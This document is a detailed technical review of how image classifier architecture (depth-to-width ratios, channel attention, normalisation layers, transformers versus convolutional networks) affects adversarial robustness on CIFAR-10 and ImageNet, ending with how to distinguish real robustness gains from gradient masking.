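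Huang and colleagues explain their results with the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. For a network of n fully connected layers with independent Gaussian weights and an activation like ReLU, they bound its expected value by

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

where h_j is the width of layer j and σ_j the standard deviation of its weights. If every layer has width h, each factor is 2√h σ. Making all layers four times wider then doubles every factor, so the bound for a 34-layer network grows by 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. No real network becomes that much more sensitive. The calculation holds σ fixed, but common initialisation schemes shrink σ in proportion to 1/√h, and then the factor doesn't depend on the width at all.

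The bound also predicts that a cut to any stage should help, so it gives no reason to single out the last one. Huang and colleagues checked this by measuring how much attacks could change each block's output. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive, but not the whole network. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but didn't improve robust accuracy. Only cuts to the last stage both lowered sensitivity and raised robustness. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the last stage matters most because it's closest to the output, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

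In one small check on ImageNet, the last stage of a ResNet-50 was narrowed to 40% of its width, and the whole network was scaled back up to its original parameter count and trained with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues. PGD-10 accuracy at 4/255 rose from 30.5% to 31.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 55.5% to 56.6%. These gains are small, and smaller than the same idea gave on CIFAR-10.

### The 7:3 rule

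*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* studies the same question on CIFAR-10 with a much larger grid. The researchers trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths, and found no substantial correlation between robust accuracy and total depth or total width. Networks with the same FLOPs still differed a lot in robust accuracy, depending on how their blocks and channels were spread over the stages. Based on the best networks, they recommend giving the three stages blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

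They then varied the split between depth and width at fixed FLOPs. They measured it by the share

$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}$$

with W_i as the widening factor, not the number of channels. Robust accuracy rose steadily until r_D reached about 0.7 and dropped quickly beyond it, so they recommend a total depth to total width ratio of 7:3. The standard WideResNet-28-10 is far from this, with three stages of four blocks and a widening factor of 10, which makes r_D = 12/42 = 0.29.

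Their smallest network under the rule has three stages, with 14, 14 and 7 blocks (35 in total) and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3 (15 in total). It was more robust than a WideResNet-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters and 8 times as many FLOPs. This study is the strongest evidence for depth, because the researchers held computation fixed and covered a wide range of sizes. They didn't test the rule on ImageNet, where networks usually have a fourth stage that it doesn't cover.

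### The width-depth ratio on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues wanted a rule that works for any number of stages. They define the width-depth ratio of a network with n stages as

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

with W_i as the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions. They leave the last stage out because earlier work had shown that it should be small. For ResNet-50, the ratio is

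$$\tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\tfrac{64}{3}+\tfrac{128}{4}+\tfrac{256}{6}\Big)=\tfrac{1}{3}(21.3+32+42.7)=32$$

To find the best width-to-depth ratio, Peng and colleagues drew random networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, keeping to about ResNet-50's 26 million parameters. They trained the networks on ImageNet with the fast one-step recipe. Clean and PGD accuracy both fell as the ratio rose, but training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. They recommend a ratio between 7.5 and 13.5, which is where the ranges for the most robust tenth of the networks at each attack limit overlapped.

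Their own redesign of ResNet-50 has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels. Its ratio is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\tfrac{36}{5}+\tfrac{72}{8}+\tfrac{140}{13}\Big)=\tfrac{1}{3}(7.2+9+10.8)=9.0$$

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10 at 2/255 | PGD-10 at 4/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 56.1% | 42.8% | 30.6% | 12.6% |
| redesigned depths and widths | 25.8 million | 57.9% | 45.9% | 33.9% | 15.3% |

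The gain at 4/255 is 3.3 points, far more than the standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10 points over repeated runs. It is about as large as the gain from SiLU in the same experiments, and the two gains later proved largely additive when the researchers combined their changes.

The redesign changed the ratio and also cut the last stage from three blocks to one, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The ImageNet check by Huang and colleagues suggests that the last stage accounts for the smaller part of the gain, since shrinking it alone gained 0.7 points with almost the same baseline. However, they reduced that stage's width and kept its depth the same.

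The more serious problem is that the published channel counts don't match the published parameter count. Standard ResNet blocks with those depths and widths would give a network of about 8 million parameters, but Peng and colleagues report 25.8 million. The blocks must be wider than listed or differ from ResNet-50's in some other way, so the figures of 9.0 and 32 may not be comparable. By the block formula, the listed shape also does about 1.7 times as much computation per weight as ResNet-50, because most of its weights act on the finer grid of the third stage. That extra computation may account for some of the 3.3 points.

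The recommended range for the ratio agrees with the 7:3 rule where we can compare them. The smallest network under that rule has 80 and 224 channels in its first two stages, so its ratio is (80/14 + 224/14)/2 = 10.9, in the middle of the range. WideResNet-28-10 has a ratio of 60. The range agrees less well with the 2021 results, in which the reshaped network was more robust than WideResNet-34-12 but further from the range, with a ratio of 96 compared with 58. A small last stage apparently helps even when the rest of the network gets wider.

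### Deeper and wider networks at the same cost

Peng and colleagues also trained existing networks with their fast recipe. WRN-50-2 and WRN-101-2 are ResNets with twice as many channels in their 3×3 convolutions. ResNeXt-50 also doubles those channels but splits each 3×3 convolution into 32 groups, which keeps it at ResNet-50's size. The ratios in the table are calculated from the standard designs.

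| Network | Width-depth ratio | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 26 million | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 64 | 25 million | 57.3% | 33.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 21 | 45 million | 58.0% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 15 | 60 million | 61.6% | 35.9% |
| WRN-50-2 | 64 | 69 million | 60.7% | 34.1% |
| WRN-101-2 | 43 | 127 million | 61.6% | 36.2% |

ResNet-152 and WRN-50-2 give the cleanest comparison of depth and width because they need almost the same FLOPs. ResNet-152 has 50 blocks, each with 17W² weights, where W is the block's number of inner channels. WRN-50-2 has 16 blocks, each with 52W² weights, because doubling the inner channels quadruples the 3×3 convolution and doubles the other two. Multiplying blocks by weights per block gives 850W² and 832W². ResNet-152 has fewer parameters and is 1.8 points more robust. Widening ResNet-101 also gained less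 robustness per parameter than deepening it. Doubling its inner channels added 82 million parameters and gained 2.3 points, while adding 17 blocks added 15 million and gained 2.0.

Width-to-depth ratios can't be compared across block types. ResNeXt-50 is the same size as ResNet-50 and has twice the ratio, so it should be less robust, but it's 2.7 points more robust. Its grouped convolutions need fewer parameters and less computation per channel, which the ratio doesn't take into account. The recommended range is therefore of little use for judging ConvNeXt-T, whose 7×7 convolutions treat each channel separately and whose ratio is 46. A ViT has only one stage, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

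Xie and colleagues made their SiLU version of ResNet-50 deeper and wider. Their wider networks are ResNeXts with two or four times as many channels in the 3×3 convolutions. They report results by how much deeper or wider each network is, which doesn't show how much compute each one uses. The second column below is calculated from the block formula.

| Network | Computation relative to ResNet-50 | Clean | PGD-200 at 4/255 |
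|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| twice as wide (ResNeXt-50) | 1.0 | 71.2% | 42.5% |
| four times as wide (ResNeXt-50) | 2.1 | 73.6% | 45.1% |
| twice as deep (ResNet-101) | 2.1 | 72.9% | 45.5% |
| three times as deep (ResNet-152) | 3.1 | 73.9% | 46.0% |

At equal compute, these results don't favour either depth or width, because the differences in robust accuracy are small and come from single runs. The network that is twice as wide reaches 42.5%, matching ResNet-50 with no more compute. The one that is four times as wide uses the same compute as ResNet-101 and reaches 45.1%, against 45.5% for ResNet-101, with better clean accuracy. ResNet-152 reaches 46.0%, half a point more than ResNet-101, with 17 more blocks.

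The two sets of experiments gave different results for ResNeXt-50. It beat ResNet-50 by 2.7 points with ReLU and the fast recipe, but by 0.2 with SiLU and longer training. Either the activation function or the recipe could explain the difference, and no experiment changes one without the other.

### Does width itself do harm?

Wide residual networks were the default for several years after Mądry and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) questioned this in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* According to Huang and colleagues, Wu, Chen and colleagues show that wider networks tend to have a larger Lipschitz constant, and compensate by regularising them more strongly. Their analysis assumes that all layers have the same width. Huang and colleagues see reshaping the network as an alternative to the extra regularisation.

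The disagreement depends partly on what we measure. A wider network can classify more clean images correctly but keep a smaller share of them correct under attack. Huang and colleagues multiplied all the widths of their 10-10-4 network by a common factor, which lets us separate the two effects. The last column is the robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

| Width factor | Parameters | Clean | PGD-20 at 8/255 | Share that survives |
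|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% | 64.1% |
| 1.0 | 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% | 62.8% |

From the second row to the last, the network grows 16-fold and gains 1.3 points of robust accuracy. All of that gain comes from better clean accuracy, since the share of correct predictions that survive the attack falls slightly. The extra width therefore didn't make predictions more stable, which is close to what Wu and colleagues argue.

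On ImageNet, by contrast, the same calculation shows no loss of stability from widening. In the fast-training results above, 54.3% of ResNet-50's correct predictions survive the attack, compared with 56.2% of WRN-50-2's. For ResNet-101 and WRN-101-2, the figures are 58.4% and 58.8%. A likely reason is that these networks still underfit ImageNet, with clean accuracies around 60%, so extra capacity of any kind helps.

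Theory doesn't settle the question. According to *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, *Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that width helps robustness in the overparameterised regime and that depth helps only under certain initialisations. That is nearly the opposite of the 7:3 rule. The two can both be right, because a theorem about very wide networks need not apply when the budget is fixed and adding channels means reducing depth.

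### What automated searches have found

In architecture search, an algorithm proposes and scores many candidate designs. Most searches for robust networks work on a cell, a small group of operations that the network repeats, and leave the total depth and width to people. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* compares three searched networks with hand-designed ones of similar FLOPs, all trained the same way with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

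| Network | Design | Parameters | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | search | 33.3 million | 47.5% |
| RACL | search | 32.5 million | 51.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | by hand | 36.5 million | 51.7% |
| AdvRush | search | 32.6 million | 52.9% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | by hand, 7:3 rule | 19.2 million | 54.4% |

Only AdvRush, whose search favors a smooth loss around the input, beat the standard network, by 1.2 points. RobustResNet-A1 did better still, but it also has a new type of block, so its lead doesn't come from depth and width alone. Searched networks can benefit from reshaping too. Huang and colleagues took a network found by DARTS, a search method for standard training, doubled its widths and cut the last stage to 40%. The reshaped network had 2.5 million parameters, compared with 6.6 million in their standard version, and PGD-20 accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.0%.

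*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the number of layers, their widths and their connections. The search left out adversarial training so that any robustness would come from the architecture. Each candidate was trained normally for at most 30 minutes, then scored on clean accuracy and accuracy under a one-step attack, with most of the weight on clean accuracy. The search started from NSGA-Net, an existing evolved network with 3.4 million parameters, and ended with one with 26.7 million.

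After longer standard training, the new network kept 47.9% of its correct predictions under the one-step attack, and NSGA-Net kept 39.7%. Under PGD-20, both kept almost none. Valentim and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially, ten times each, with a seven-step attack. Under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, NSGA-Net classified about 40% of all test images correctly, and the new network, which the search had made eight times larger, classified 34.0% correctly. The 40% that the paper's abstract gives for the new network is measured only on the images it classified correctly before the attack.

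Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed its own training recipe, which is possible, since they used the same one for both. The new network was clearly better under ℓ2 attacks, keeping 71.0% of its correct predictions compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net. But a network's accuracy under a one-step attack after standard training evidently doesn't predict how it will rank after adversarial training, at least against the attack used in that training.

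All of these searches and comparisons use small images. The closest ImageNet evidence comes from EfficientNet, a family designed by a search under standard training. In the fast-training results of Peng and colleagues, EfficientNet-B5, with 30 million parameters, reached 33.3% accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, 2.8 points better than ResNet-50 and 0.6 points worse than the ResNet-50 with redesigned depths and widths. EfficientNet also uses SiLU and squeeze-and-excitation blocks, each of which raised ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 2 points on its own, so the shape found by the search probably contributed little.

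## Do normalisation, channel attention and self-attention also matter?

Channel attention adds 1.5 to 2 points to ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet. Batch normalisation does serious harm when training batches mix clean and perturbed images. However, most ImageNet studies train only on perturbed images, and there is little evidence against it in that setting. Self-attention seems to add 0 to about 2 points. Transformers and modern convolutional networks of similar size usually have robust accuracies within a few points of each other under the attack used in training, but the gap can be much larger under other attacks.

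### Squeeze-and-excitation

The squeeze-and-excitation block gives the network a way to turn whole channels up or down depending on the image. For a grid with C channels, it computes

$$z_c=\mathrm{mean}(x_c),\qquad s=\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z)\big),\qquad \tilde{x}_c=s_c\,x_c$$

The squeeze step averages each channel over all positions, which leaves C numbers. W₁ then reduces these to C/r numbers, where r is the reduction ratio, W₂ expands them back to C, and the sigmoid turns each one into a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies its channel. The two matrices have 2C²/r weights, so with 256 channels they have 32,768 weights at r = 4 and 8,192 at r = 16.

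Peng and colleagues put the channel-attention block after the 3×3 convolution in every residual block of ResNet-50, with r = 4. By the formula, this adds about 0.6 million weights, or 2.4%. PGD-10 accuracy at 4/255 rose from 30.6% to 32.6%, and clean accuracy from 56.1% to 57.8%. In a network that already had their new depths, widths and stem, the attention block raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and clean accuracy by 2.2.

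The RegNet family provides a second comparison on ImageNet, since RegNetY is the RegNetX design with squeeze-and-excitation blocks. In the same fast-training results, the two 8-billion-FLOP versions have almost equal parameter counts, and RegNetY reached 40.2% accuracy under PGD-10 against 36.9% for RegNetX. At 3.2 billion FLOPs, RegNetY led by only 1.0 point, even with 4 million more parameters. The paired networks also differ in depth and width, so the gains can't be attributed to the blocks alone.

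*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports the opposite effect on CIFAR-10. Adding the standard block with r = 16 to a network of 265 million parameters lowered accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 by 0.6 points. Three other placements of the block lowered it by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Repeated runs of the network without the block had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the smaller losses could be noise.

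The researchers suspect that the block suppresses or amplifies channels too much. They propose residual squeeze-and-excitation, which adds the input back to the output, so each channel becomes (1 + s_c)x_c. The factor lies between 1 and 2, rather than between 0 and 1 as in the plain block, which can switch a channel off. The residual version can at most double one channel relative to another, so an attacker gains less by shifting the channel averages. It raised PGD-20 accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points for every r they tried from 16 to 64.

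Peng and colleagues instead suggest that r = 16 was too large. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network of 27 million parameters.

| Reduction ratio r | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| no block | 83.8% | 48.4% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 86.8% | 49.1% |
| 8 | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| 16 | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 83.6% | 48.2% |
| 64 | 82.9% | 47.4% |

Large ratios hurt, but r = 16 still gained 0.5 points, so the ratio alone can't explain the loss in the other paper. The networks also differ tenfold in size, and the other paper trained with TRADES by default, whereas the baseline in this sweep matches Peng and colleagues' results for ordinary adversarial training. Either difference, or chance, could reverse an effect this small.

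On CIFAR-10, the gain in robust accuracy came entirely from better clean accuracy, because with r = 4 the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack fell slightly, from 57.7% to 56.6%. On ImageNet, that share rose from 54.6% to 56.4%. Neither paper reports a sweep over r or a test of the residual version on ImageNet, so r = 4 works there but may not be the best setting.

### Why clean and perturbed images need different statistics

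Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. In training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. At test time, the layer uses running averages stored during training.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and variance 3 on perturbed ones. A batch with equal numbers of both has mean 0.5 and variance 2.25, so batch normalisation subtracts 0.5 and divides by 1.5. The clean images then have mean −0.33 and standard deviation 0.67, and the perturbed images have mean +0.33 and standard deviation 1.15. Neither group is normalised, and the next layer has to process both distributions.

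Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, kept separate normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed images in a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, while passing both through the same convolutions. In 20 randomly chosen channels, perturbed images produced larger means and variances than clean ones.

They then measured how much it mattered by training with a 30-step attack at 16/255 and testing with 2,000 steps. The attack was targeted, which means it succeeded only if the network predicted one randomly chosen wrong class. That is much harder than causing just any error, so these figures can't be compared with others at 4/255.

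| Images in training | Statistics | Accuracy under targeted PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|
| clean and perturbed | shared | 20.9% |
| clean and perturbed | separate | 38.3% |
| perturbed only | one set | 39.2% |

Separate statistics recovered nearly all of the 18.3 points lost through mixing. The result in the table uses the statistics for perturbed images. With the statistics for clean images, the same network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than a network with standard training (78.9%).

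Users don't know whether an incoming image is clean or perturbed, so they have to choose one set of statistics and give up most of the benefit of the other. Leaving clean images out of training is simpler and gives the same robustness. The objective of Mądry and colleagues leaves them out, and most of the ImageNet networks compared in earlier sections were trained that way, so the mixing problem doesn't arise in their training.

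A smaller remaining problem is that the layer behaves differently in training and at test time. When Xie and Yuille made the two consistent, the network trained only on perturbed images gained another 3.0 points. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) also traces the vulnerability to the stored averages, which no longer fit when adversarial images shift the layer's inputs. Computing the statistics from the test batch instead removed the extra vulnerability, but this requires large test batches and makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch.

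### Other normalisation layers, or none

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva et al., 2019) reports that batch normalisation lowers robustness to small perturbations by double-digit percentages on five datasets. If so, replacing it should improve robustness. Layer normalisation and group normalisation, which splits the channels into groups, compute their statistics within a single image, so clean and perturbed images do not affect each other's normalisation.

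The direct comparisons of normalisation methods used small images, and no alternative clearly beat batch normalisation. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, batch normalisation beat instance normalisation, which normalises each channel of each image separately, by 2.1 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (51.4% to 49.3%). On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 16.3% and 8.2%. Group normalisation was 0.5 points ahead of batch normalisation under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, but the researchers ranked batch normalisation first overall. They also say that it beats layer normalisation, but their results table has no row for layer normalisation.

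The best robust networks on ImageNet, ConvNeXt and ViT, use layer normalisation. This is weak evidence that layer normalisation itself helps, since these networks differ from ResNet in almost everything else. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues tested a network with only the normalisation changed. Networks with batch normalisation can also do well. Peng and colleagues' final ResNet-50 keeps it and reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about the same as the 44.0% of the patchify ViT-S that Singh and colleagues trained for 300 epochs.

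Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, went further and removed the layer altogether. Their method, NoFrost, uses an existing variant of ResNet that rescales the weights instead of the activations:

$$\hat{W}_{ij}=\gamma\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{N}}$$

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of row i of the weight matrix, γ is a constant and N is the number of weights in the row. (The paper calls N the batch size, but the scaling only works if N is the row length.) The squares of the new weights in each row sum to γ², so if the inputs are independent with variance 1, the output has variance γ² whatever the original weights were. This keeps the size of the signal stable without using any statistics from the images.

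They trained a ResNet-50 on equal parts of clean and perturbed images for 90 epochs, with ten attack steps at 8/255.

| ResNet-50 | Clean | PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| batch normalisation | 59.3% | 13.6% |
| no normalisation | 74.1% | 23.6% |

These are some of the largest gains claimed for any component, but the baseline is weak. Singh and colleagues list a ResNet-50, trained by other researchers at 8/255, with 54.9% clean accuracy and 19.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test than the one used for NoFrost. NoFrost's robust accuracy is about 4 points higher, and the difference in attacks could account for that whole gap. When Peng and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255, its AutoAttack accuracy was 4.0 points below its PGD-100 accuracy.

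The gain in clean accuracy is much larger and harder to explain away. Part of it should come from the clean images in the training batches, which a network with shared batch statistics handles badly. NoFrost was also 12.0 points more accurate than a network with separate statistics under the first of AutoAttack's attacks, at about equal clean accuracy. So removing normalisation looks useful for training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. These results don't show whether it helps when all the training images are perturbed.

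### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of network in a unified training setup. Convolutional networks trained with the transformer's recipe were about as robust as transformers, both to small perturbations and to attacks that rewrite one patch of the image. Several earlier comparisons had found transformers much more robust, but Bai and colleagues argue that these were unfair because the networks differed in training data, size and recipe. Transformers did better only on images that differ from the training set in other ways, such as corrupted or restyled pictures, which Bai and colleagues attribute to self-attention.

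The ResNet-50 in this comparison used GELU as part of levelling the comparison. Peng and colleagues list an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.5% at 4/255 for both this network and DeiT-S, a transformer with the ViT-S design. Singh and colleagues retested both networks on 5,000 images under three threat models.

| Network from Bai and colleagues | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
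| ViT-S | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |

The transformer and ResNet-50 tie only under the attack used in training. Under ℓ2 attacks, the transformer's accuracy is 23 points higher. Attention probably doesn't explain this gap, because replacing ResNet-50's stem with a patchify stem raised its ℓ2 accuracy by almost as much in Croce and Hein's experiments.

The isotropic ConvNeXt allows a cleaner test, since it differs from the ViT mainly in using convolutions instead of attention. These are the AutoAttack accuracies at ℓ∞ 4/255 from Singh and colleagues' four recipes:

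| Recipe | ViT-S, patchify | Isotropic ConvNeXt, patchify | ViT-S, conv. stem | Isotropic ConvNeXt, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 31.7% | 34.4% | 33.5% |
| + initial weights from clean training | 39.1% | 38.9% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| + heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 38.5% | 44.0% | 42.1% |
| + 300 epochs in place of 50 | 44.0% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

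With a patchify stem, attention makes no measurable difference under any recipe. With a convolutional stem, it adds 0.9 to 2.5 points, but the ViT also uses about 6% more FLOPs. Under ℓ2, the two networks with convolutional stems differ by at most 1.2 points in every row. ConvNeXt-T, which has stages and no attention, reached 49.5% with the best recipe, so dividing a network into stages seems to matter at least as much as choosing convolution or attention.

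### ViT-B against ConvNeXt-B

The difference between the two families is clearer in larger networks. Singh and colleagues used two attack steps to train ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, each with a convolutional stem and about 88 million parameters.

| Network | Epochs | FLOPs (billion) | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 50 | 17.9 | 74.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50 | 16.0 | 75.3% | 54.4% | 50.1% | 24.8% |
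| ViT-B | 250 | 17.9 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 16.0 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B is 1.5 points more accurate than ViT-B under ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT-B is 7.2 points more accurate under ℓ2 and 8.7 under ℓ1. The longer training raised both networks' ℓ∞ accuracy by about 2 points. It also raised ViT-B's accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but lowered ConvNeXt-B's.

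Which network is better therefore depends on the attacker. If the attacker is limited to ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, ConvNeXt-B is slightly better and needs 11% fewer FLOPs. If the attacker may use any of the three norms, a network's accuracy is at most the lowest figure in its row, which is 32.1% for ViT-B and 23.3% for ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, and add that ConvNeXt is much easier to train at small sizes.

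The ViT's advantage under ℓ2 and ℓ1 may come from keeping one grid size throughout the network rather than from self-attention. Among the small networks with convolutional stems, the isotropic ConvNeXt, which also keeps one grid size but has no attention, beat ConvNeXt-T by 3.3 points under ℓ1. Swin-B has attention but changes grid size between stages, and its ℓ1 accuracy is 23.9%, close to ConvNeXt-B's. XCiT-L12, a hybrid that keeps one grid size, reached only 23.7%, but it was trained with a different recipe, so this result doesn't rule the idea out. Nobody has trained an isotropic ConvNeXt at the base size to test it.

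### What later comparisons add

Among networks with stages, those with attention are slightly more robust under ℓ∞. Singh and colleagues' table includes a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B that another group trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps, and they scored about the same under AutoAttack (56.2% and 55.8%). The gap is wider between the large versions in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), where Swin-L reached 62.3% and ConvNeXt-L 60.1%. Both have about 197 million parameters and were trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps. However, these two scores come from only 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

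*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports contrary evidence from fine-tuning with little training data, where settings were tuned for each configuration instead of using one recipe for all. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets often performed best across five types of perturbation, and hybrids of convolution and attention also looked promising. This setting differs greatly from adversarial training on the whole of ImageNet, and the ranking depends on the quality of the available pre-trained weights as well as on the architecture.

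All of these gaps are small compared with the effect of the training recipe. In Singh and colleagues' table, three patchify ViT-Bs with identical layers scored 43.0%, 50.0% and 53.5% under AutoAttack after different training. An unsuitable recipe can also give poor results for both convolutional networks and transformers. Peng and colleagues' fast one-step method worked badly for ConvNeXt-T and for Swin-T, which scored 18.5% under PGD-10, against 30.4% for ResNet-50. They blame the optimiser, the learning rate and the augmentation, and ConvNeXt-T's poor result supports this explanation because that network has no attention.

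## How can a real gain be told from gradient masking?

A measured gain is real if it holds under attacks that don't depend on the gradients a new component may have masked. For an ImageNet architecture, the most useful evidence is a gain of about the same size under PGD and AutoAttack. The redesigned ResNets of Peng and colleagues show such a gain. Xie and colleagues' SiLU ResNet-50 passed their checks, but they used only forms of PGD in those checks and report no AutoAttack result for that network.

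### How an attack can fail on a fragile network

If the gradient is missing or misleading, a gradient-based attack can fail on a picture that some other permitted change would have pushed into the wrong class. The test then counts that picture as robust. There are several ways for a network to cause this:

- A layer can have zero slope. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the example of a network that rounds its class scores to a very fine grid. The decisions barely change, but a rounding function has a slope of zero wherever it has one at all, so the attack has no direction to follow.
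- A layer can jump. The gradient is then correct at one point and useless a tiny distance away.
- The network can use random numbers at test time, so that a gradient computed from one draw is wrong for the next.
- The class scores can be so large that the gradient of the loss vanishes.

Scaling up a network's scores can mask its gradients without changing its decisions. If a network scores the correct class 5 higher than its only serious rival, the rival gets a probability of about 0.007, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability. Multiplying all the scores by 40 leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, but it raises the margin to 200 and lowers the rival's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is exactly zero.

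Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant brought the gradient back, and PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate. Their more general remedy is a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$-\,\frac{s_1-s_2}{s_1-s_3}$$

For a picture that the network classifies correctly, the loss is −(s₁ − s₂)/(s₁ − s₃), where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three highest class scores in descending order. If the scores are 8, 5 and 2, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 40 gives the same loss, −120/240. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss aimed at particular wrong classes.

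*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gave the first full account of gradient masking. It examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The two presented as robust on ImageNet fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

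That conclusion applies to training with a strong attack. A network trained with a weak attack can learn to mask gradients even without an unusual layer. The Inception network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples probably did this, since it withstood one-step attacks but not stronger ones.

### An activation function that collapsed under testing

The clearest architectural example is an activation function. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposes replacing ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer's output and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.49 and −0.2 become 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0. If a perturbation raises the third value to 0.51, the output becomes 0.9, 0, 0.51 and 0, so a change of 0.02 gives the later layers a very different input. These jumps are meant to deprive attackers of useful gradients,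 and the paper's networks beat ReLU networks under several gradient-based attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues retested the idea with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The original paper claimed 13.1% robust accuracy without adversarial training and 50.0% with it, using attacks with only 20 to 40 steps and a single start. Its only test that didn't use the network's own gradients relied on perturbations made on a separately trained copy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes that test as weak.

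When Tramèr and colleagues raised the number of attack steps to 400, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack made no steady progress. Their plots of the loss near clean images showed flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input, so the gradient at any point reflected only the plateau around it. An attack that averaged the gradient over many random points around the image found a useful direction, and accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

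The second figure matters more here. A ResNet-18 with ReLU keeps a substantial share of its accuracy after adversarial training, so the new activation function made training worse. This probably happened because the attack used in training also failed. If the inner step can't find adversarial examples, the outer step has no hard examples to train on. A component that masks gradients can therefore remove robustness while appearing to add it.

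### The standard checks

The usual checks test relations that must hold for any network if the attack is working properly. Most come from Athalye and colleagues' list of five warning signs.

| Check | Expected if the attack works | Sign of masking |
|---|---|---|
| more steps | accuracy falls, then levels off | one step does more damage than many |
| larger radius | accuracy falls all the way to zero | accuracy stays above zero |
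| gradient-free attack | does no better than the gradient attack | does better |
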